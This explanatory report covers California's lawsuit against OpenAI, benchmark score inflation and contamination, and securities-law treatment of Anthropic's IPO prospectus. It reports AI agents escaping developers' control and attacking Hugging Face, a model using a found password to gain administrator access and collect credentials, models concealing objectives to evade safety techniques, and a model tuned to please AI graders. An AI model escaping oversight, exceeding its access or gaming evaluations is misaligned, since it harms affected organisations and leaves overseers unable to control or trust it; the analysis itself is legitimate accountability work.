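On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which agents escaped OpenAI's control. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public", which the state has yet to prove.

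The complaint objects to OpenAI's alleged public assurances that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to hold them, and ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

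Of these assurances, the claim of constant oversight is the easiest to disprove, because a company that constantly oversees its agents should notice when hundreds of them spend two and a half days attacking another business. The claim of "robust" monitoring is harder, because people can argue about what "robust" means. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words and which tests they referred to.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53, and the penalties Bonta seeks are those of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 might still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to act on breaches of other statutes. The allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies looks very much like a claim under SB 53. According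 to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, these policies include the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework.

The older laws give the state advantages over SB 53. SB 53 covers misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. Judges can also order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

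The nuisance claim alleges that testing dangerous models with poor safeguards interferes with rights that the public shares, and it does not depend on OpenAI's promises. Bonta said at a press conference, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). If courts accept this claim, a developer won't be able to protect itself by promising less. But courts would have to decide which safeguards are "proper", a question that SB 53 leaves to the companies.

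According to the complaint cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the same complaint. How damaging the gap is depends on what counts as losing control. Opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a foreign health database might each count as one incident. OpenAI may also have found some of the cases after its public reports.

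SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to publish the rest. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public, and most types involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The gap therefore matters mainly if OpenAI gave the impression that its public list was complete.

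Bonta complains that his office can't settle such questions because OpenAI has withheld the details. The complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Hirst and Hossain report, but they would need material to examine.

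The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, pay restitution, and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, those penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, counting individual communications as violations at $1,250 each.

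OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against instructions (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI is uniquely reckless, and it may influence what a judge orders, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI's assurances were true when it gave them.

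### Federal law

Congress could let a federal regulator, rather than developers, set the thresholds. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

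## Benchmark scores announced with new models

SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements does not cover most of the scores developers announce with new models. These scores are the most precise capability claims developers make, and other people can sometimes repeat the measurement. But an accurate score can still mislead, because the developer often chooses the setup, the version of the model and the tests to report, and may have seen the questions beforehand.

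### Two setups, two rankings

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games. It used a "provider adapter", which lets a model use its developer's own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, which is the same for every developer.

These percentages measure how efficiently a model completes levels, not the share of games it solves. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model takes with the median among people who completed that level. A model scores 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more actions than the median. This baseline leaves out people who failed, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 percent.

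| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by 11 points on the standard setup, and Astra leads with the adapter. (Fable's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one figure per model, evidently the higher one for these four.)

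The two setups differ mainly in how much of its earlier work the model retains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested on the official setup in July, the software discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says its own products use both settings.

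ARC Prize had a good reason for giving every model the same plain setup. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). The high score reflected the skill of the harness's builders. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, later rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

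Chollet's distinction is sensible, and it makes the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* too harsh. Much the same memory features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 percent, so most of the later rise to 99.9 percent came from a better model. But of GPT-6 Astra's two scores, the higher is more useful to customers who will use OpenAI's memory features, and the lower to people who want to compare models under equal conditions. OpenAI wrote at the top of its launch announcement that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the setup there.

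People can also mistakenly compare scores from different sets of questions. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3 percent beat the 30.2 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's apparently came from the Semi-Private ones. On the official setup, Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public games but only 7.8 percent on the Semi-Private ones, so the comparison favoured OpenAI.

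### Meta's 27 variants

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. On LMArena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64 percent of the time.

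Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena's rankings, but released a different version. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so its claim about the score was literally true, but developers who downloaded Maverick did not get the model that earned the score. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and tightened its rules.

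Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. They studied about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the scores they liked. Those companies also got more data on what voters ask and prefer. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7 percent.

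This data is valuable for training. When the researchers made it 70 percent of a small model's training mix, the model's win rate on a separate test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This doesn't prove that the large companies gained as much on the live leaderboard. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points by chance alone.

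### How picking the best score inflates it

A developer that tests many variants and announces the best score will tend to announce a lucky one. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a model would pass 50 percent of such tasks in the long run. The standard error, the typical size of the luck in its score on this test, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the model will score between 46.5 and 53.5 percent about two times in three.

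Now suppose that the developer has ten variants, each with a true rate of 50 percent, and that their errors are independent. The best of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or 5.4 points, above the true rate, so the developer will announce about 55 percent on average. With 27 variants it would announce about 57. A competitor that built one equally good model and tested it once would announce 50 on average and appear to be behind.

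In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because variants of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If half of the variation in their scores is shared, the best of ten scores is inflated by a little under 4 points. Developers have good reasons to test variants, since some really are better. The inflation comes from announcing the score used to pick the winner. If the developer tests the winner in this example again on 200 new tasks, it will score 50 percent on average.

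LMArena made a similar argument in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that visitors keep voting on a model after its release, so the effect of a lucky start fades. It added that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. It also disputed some of the study's figures, including the share of open models. New votes do correct for luck, but only after the launch, when fewer people are paying attention. They also can't correct for a developer tuning its model to voters' tastes. Maverick fell so far mainly because Meta released a different model from the one voters had rated, which is a bigger problem than luck.

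Selection can also happen within a single test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games with their own harness. They then reran every game where it scored below 80, using the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. They published this rule and noted that ARC Prize had not verified the result. Part of the gain came from using a better model, but rerunning only the low-scoring games can also raise the score by chance. If a model has a 50 percent chance of passing each task, rerunning its failures once with the same model raises its expected score to 75 percent. Rerunning gains nothing if the model always passes the same half of the tasks.

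Developers also choose which tests to show. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 are "somewhat selected" to make its models look cheap for their ability, and that some include only OpenAI models. The other results are a click away, so in this case a careful reader can correct for the selection.

### Who has seen the questions

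Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization rather than skill. Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Stanford's 2025 index of AI companies' transparency, which found that no major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and the tests it used.

Even a secret test raises doubts if the developer of the model being tested has paid for it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had funded the test. Epoch AI, the research group that built it, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted that it should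 have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which skills to practise or which prompts work. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the gap, if any, came from OpenAI's access to the problems.

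Doubts about one test need not extend to the ability it measures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Anyone who doubts that figure can look at problems that had no known answer to leak. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Tests made from public material can become less reliable even if nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. For each one, a model has to write a bug fix that passes the project's tests. The original fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advised other developers to do the same (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI had found that leading models could reproduce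 some of the original fixes or details of the problems from memory.

It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of those tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The faulty tests affected about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a skilled programmer who had never seen the original fixes could struggle to score much above 84 percent. A model that had memorized the right function name would pass. The best score had reached 80.9 percent by then, so further gains might have come from memorization as much as skill.

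An Anthropic model held the record, so OpenAI had a reason to want the benchmark dropped. But OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024, when it paid programmers to remove bad problems, and its own models were also contaminated. The problems are public, so others can check OpenAI's findings.

Benchmark questions stay useful longer when they are kept private. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores on its earlier puzzle tests only for two unpublished sets, one called Semi-Private and one fully private. The Semi-Private set is less secure because ARC Prize has to send its questions to a company's servers to test that company's model.

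### The same index score, but 17 points apart at work

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what people take it to measure. A test can have fresh questions and a fair setup, with no selective reporting of results, and still lack validity for a given purpose.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on it. Epoch AI then gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

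Most benchmarks do not test for the weaknesses Epoch found. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A benchmark problem usually comes with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check, whereas an employee often has to work out what is wanted. Mowshowitz, describing everyday use, writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

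Epoch's result is limited because the tasks came from one organisation that does a particular kind of research, and that organisation's staff judged the answers. A law firm or a hospital might find a smaller gap, or find Astra ahead. The result also doesn't show that the index is wrong, since an accurate average over many tests can still be a poor guide to how a model performs for one employer. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on twenty of its own tasks than from either company's launch page.

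### What to publish with a score

Several recent proposals would make developers publish more of this information. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that leaderboards curb selective reporting by limiting the number of private variants each developer can test and forbidding developers to withdraw a score after submission. Chollet's condition that testers report settings and cost addresses the test setup, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

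Vishwarupe and colleagues have the most detailed proposal, for papers about safety at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper and attach a scope statement to each. In the paper's invented example, the scope statement says that the researchers tested a release candidate with its safeguards switched off, offline and without agent tools, and that they had not estimated how often the model that graded the answers made mistakes. Authors would also give a margin of uncertainty for every number. How much they have to disclose would depend on how dangerous the material is:

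| Tier | Who sees the test material | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

The proposal would not have changed any of the announcements above, because it covers conference papers and developers announce scores on their own websites. It also excludes bare benchmark scores unless the authors use them to support a conclusion about safety. But its list of claims and its scope statements would work just as well for an ordinary launch.

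Some developers and researchers will object to the cost. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both setups, and the costs it lists add up to about $360,000. Running everything five times to measure how much the scores vary would cost about $1.8 million. Repeats would be useful because some of the results are odd. On the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off and 17.5 percent with a little reasoning, and one set of runs can't show whether that was chance. A large developer can afford repeats but a university usually can't, so a rule that required them from everyone might leave testing to the companies. Much of the missing information would cost almost nothing to publish, though, because a developer already knows how many variants it tried, which one it released and what settings it used.

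The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. The details of a test for biological weapons could help someone build one, and a company may not want competitors to know how it gets the best out of its models. For the first concern, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review by a panel. If that is too risky, authors can still mention the result but can't use it to argue that a model is safe. This puts the burden of secrecy on the person making the claim, which is fair. But the panel's members would have to be experts who don't work for AI companies, and it would review at most five papers in its trial year. ARC Prize's table alone lists more than 30 model releases between June and November 2026.

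Publishing test questions also spoils them, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Vishwarupe and colleagues' public tier asks for prompts and datasets. They list misuse, security, privacy and legal risk as reasons to withhold these, but not the risk of spoiling the test, although authors may publish substitutes for the real data. A tester could release a few retired questions with the full scoring rules, keep the rest private, and let an outside group run the test. That group should be financially independent of the developer, or at least disclose the funding before it publishes the score.

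## Securities law, false claims about AI and Anthropic's prospectus

A developer that exaggerates a benchmark score on its website mostly risks embarrassment. If it is selling shares at the time, investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, may sue it. Anthropic took on more of this risk in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. It had to describe its models, research and safety problems in a prospectus, and it is liable for errors in that document.

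### How courts sort what companies tell investors

US courts treat facts, opinions, forecasts and mere praise differently. Suppose a company that sells an AI agent for repairing software tells investors one of the following.

| Statement | Type | When the company is liable |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent repaired 90 percent of reported bugs last quarter without human help" | Fact | If the figure is wrong and matters to investors |
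| The same, but the company counted only easy bugs | Half-truth | If leaving out the selection misleads investors |
| "Our agent is a magical colleague" | Puffery | Almost never |
| "We believe our agent is the most reliable on the market" | Opinion | If the company doesn't believe it, or hides facts that undercut it |
| "Our agent will repair 95 percent of bugs by the end of next year" | Forecast | Rarely, if the company adds specific warnings |

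Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud provision, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead investors because the company left out a material fact. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), investors sued a company that stored high-sulphur fuel oil and had not told them that a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened that business. The Supreme Court held that the ban on half-truths does not cover pure silence, so investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A company can therefore say nothing about its agent's success rate without violating this rule, but if it publishes a flattering rate, it may have to explain how it chose the bugs it tested the agent on. Investors who sue must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or,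 in most courts, was reckless about it.

The statement also has to be material. In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Basic v. Levinson (1988) extended the test to events that might never happen. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price the buyer later paid. The Court held that the materiality of such an event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. For example, if there is a 5 percent chance that a safety failure will force a developer to withdraw a model that brings in half its revenue, the expected loss is 2.5 percent of revenue. Many investors would want to know that, although the Court set no numerical cut-off.

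The investors in Basic had sold too cheaply. Securities law can therefore also reach a developer that understates what its models can do.

Lower courts developed the puffery defence. In a much-cited case against JPMorgan Chase (2009), a federal appeals court held that investors could not rely on general praise, such as the bank calling its risk management "highly disciplined". In the suit against Upstart, an online lender, the court dismissed "fairly magical thing" as too loose but let the investors continue suing over Upstart's more concrete claims about how its AI model compared with traditional credit scoring.

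The leading case on opinions is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that would change how a reasonable investor understood it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes "we believe our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" implies that somebody has tested the model properly.

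Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. Investors can't win a private suit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour doesn't stop the SEC from suing or protect statements about the present. If a company writes that its agent "already works and will soon work better", only the words "will soon work better" qualify as a forecast.

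### First share sales and later corrections

The statutory safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", courts may still dismiss a suit over a forecast that came with specific warnings.

It also faces Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Before the sale, the company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus it gives buyers. If that document contains a material error, or omits something material that the law required, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences, mainly that something else caused the loss. Its chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors must sign the document. They are personally liable, as are the banks that sell the shares, unless they can show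 that they investigated with reasonable care. Courts judge each statement as of the day the registration statement took effect.

After that day, US law imposes no general duty to keep the public informed. Many courts recognise a duty to correct a statement that was false when the company made it, but they disagree about statements that were true at the time and have since gone out of date. A federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a duty to update in Stransky v. Cummins Engine (1995), while courts in New York and Philadelphia have accepted a narrow one. Listed companies update investors in quarterly and annual reports, and must announce certain events, such as a change of auditor, within four business days. A model reaching a capability threshold is not one of those events. A developer could therefore wait until its next report to disclose it, or longer if the fact is not material, unless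 its silence makes an earlier statement misleading.

### What authorities have punished as "AI washing"

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much a product or company uses AI. US authorities have brought several AI-washing cases under the laws that protect investors.

| Company | Claim | What authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | Its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
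| Global Predictions, investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts" | Both claims were false or misleading | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help, and its first units ran on another company's technology | Order to stop, but no fine, January 2025 |
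| Nate, shopping app | Its AI completed purchases without people | The share of automated purchases was effectively zero, and contractors placed the orders by hand | SEC and prosecutors charged the founder with fraud, April 2025 |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought its cases against them under the law on investment advisers, not Rule 10b-5. Delphia had told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used its clients' data in this way, but it kept making the claim in some communications until 2023. In Presto's case, the SEC relied partly on a provision that requires only negligence, and it waived a fine because of the company's cooperation and poor finances. Nate had never sold shares to the public, but the anti-fraud rules also protect private investors, who had put more than $42 million into the company and lost almost all of it.

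These cases were relatively easy because they depended mostly on whether AI was doing the work at all. An investigator could check that by looking for the algorithm, or for contractors doing the work instead. None required the SEC to test a powerful model or decide whether an ability deserved a name like "AGI" or "Critical". They show that authorities will act on a plain lie about AI, but they are weak evidence of how the law would apply to a disputed benchmark score.

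Consumer law has dealt with a claim closer to a benchmark score. Workado, a small software company, advertised that its tool was 98 percent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had put the figure at 53 percent for general-purpose text. Guessing would score about 50 percent on an even mix of human and AI writing. Workado had told customers that its model was trained on a wide range of writing, including blogs and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC said it was built to classify only academic work.

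Because Workado gave a number, customers could have checked it easily. A tool that is right 98 percent of the time will make three or more mistakes in 20 texts less than 1 percent of the time, so a teacher who saw three mistakes in the first 20 essays would have had good reason to doubt the claim. If Workado had advertised "amazing accuracy", three mistakes would not have disproved it. But Workado's number was incomplete. A checkable accuracy claim has to state what kind of text it covers, and 98 percent might have been closer to the truth for academic papers.

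Workado settled without a fine, but it may not make claims about its tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. The FTC applies much the same principle to advertisers in general. The principle is stricter than Rule 10b-5 in one respect, because an advertiser can break the law by making an objective claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor has to prove that the statement was false or misleading.

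### How Anthropic reworded its statement on self-improvement

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. On the cover, the company states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that saying otherwise is a crime. SEC staff review such filings and ask questions, but they do not test the company's models.

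Anthropic amended the filing twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared the versions and found that each time Anthropic changed what it told investors about AI speeding up its own research.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy |
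| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The change from "may not" to "had in the past" matters legally because a federal appeals court held in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that warning of a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet had left its general warnings about data security unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' private data. If Anthropic had already missed an acceleration and had kept the October wording until the sale, investors could have made the same complaint, but the amendment left them much less to complain about.

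The reason for the revisions is unclear. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updates the accounts. Between the two amendments, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic may also have made the revisions because it had learned more.

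The 10 November amendment also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. That sentence could still have been literally true, but it might have confused investors if it appeared next to an unqualified claim that the company had met the threshold, and it might have reassured them too much without such a claim.

### Fact, opinion, forecast or puffery

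The registration statement contains every type of statement that courts distinguish, and the table sorts six examples by type. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) is the source for the two on the models' break-ins and the one on safety measures, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) is the source for the one on code.

| Statement | Type | What would make it false or misleading |
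|---|---|---|
| Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests | Fact | Records of a fifth model, if Anthropic knew of it |
| Anthropic found no evidence that those models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight | Fact about the search, with an implied opinion about the models | Contrary evidence in its files, or a very superficial search |
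| Models write "a large and growing share" of Anthropic's code | Fact, loosely worded | A small or shrinking share |
| Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research | Opinion that rests on a forecast | Executives who didn't believe it, or undisclosed forecasts that contradicted it |
| Capabilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop safety measures | Forecast | Proof that this had already happened |
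| Anthropic's structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility | Mostly puffery | Very little |

A court might sort some of these differently. For instance, it is a fact that Anthropic made a determination about the threshold, which minutes of a meeting could prove, but whether the determination was right is a matter of opinion because the policy leaves open how to measure overall progress.

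The statement about the four models is the easiest to check, because it includes a number and an event. Anthropic also described one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. The owner of the system could confirm or dispute each step.

The statement about code is also factual, but it would be true at 55 percent or at 95, and an investor might care a lot about the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, the share of research that its models already do is one of the most important facts about the company. Nolan also quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform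 our research, including our safety research", but "increasingly" could describe a rise from 2 percent to 3.

Anthropic was much more exact about its finances. According to Rijo, it reported third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Accounting rules define revenue, and outside accountants check a company's annual figures and accept liability for their opinion. No comparable rule defines a model's share of research, and no outside expert had to certify it.

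In a video shown to investors during Anthropic's roadshow, the series of presentations before a share sale, chief executive Dario Amodei said "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", in which humanity would solve problems that had eluded it for millennia (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). This statement is very hard to challenge as false because "I think" makes it an opinion, "if we do this right" adds a condition, "can" claims only a possibility, and there is no deadline. A roadshow video is normally not part of the registration statement, so Section 11 would not apply to it, though anti-fraud rules would.

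### Complaints about length and omissions

Mills counts 69,800 words on risk in the October filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The risk section would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the whole document is 335 pages long, and cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

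The warnings about AI itself are less common. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company also warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it less able to measure how well they are aligned.

Critics disagree about whether the filing is candid. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Anthropic disclosed more about catastrophic risk than other companies selling shares have, but less than someone who takes its executives' public remarks seriously might expect. Amodei has put the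 probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but a phrase like "could pose" would also fit a probability of 0.1 percent.

Anthropic has a legal reason for such caution. One risk it lists is that opponents could use its public remarks about AI's dangers against it in court (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). If a company publishes a probability of disaster and the disaster happens, victims can cite the number as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

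Chakravorti, a business school dean, objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not to anyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing skills because of it. He maintains a register of 103 AI risks, including Kenyan workers having to label disturbing material and a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagging people in the Netherlands. Both cases involved other organisations' systems, so Anthropic's lawyers had little reason to include them. But overreliance also matters to investors. If customers save money with Claude only by not checking its work, some of those savings will disappear once they start checking.

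He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", reporting who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' interests with those of other people it affects. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, but only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance.

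### The sale, and OpenAI's filing

When the roadshow opened on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares rose on 19 November, their first day of trading. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks had also exercised an option to buy 147 million more shares. In total, buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares.

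Section 11 lets these buyers recover at most the difference between the offering price and what the shares are later worth. They have no claim while the shares trade above the $83 offering price. If the price fell to $73 because a material statement in the filing proved false, the maximum damages would be $10 a share, or about $11.3 billion if every share qualified. Settlements are usually far below the maximum, but even one percent of it would be more than a hundred times SB 53's top penalty for a violation.

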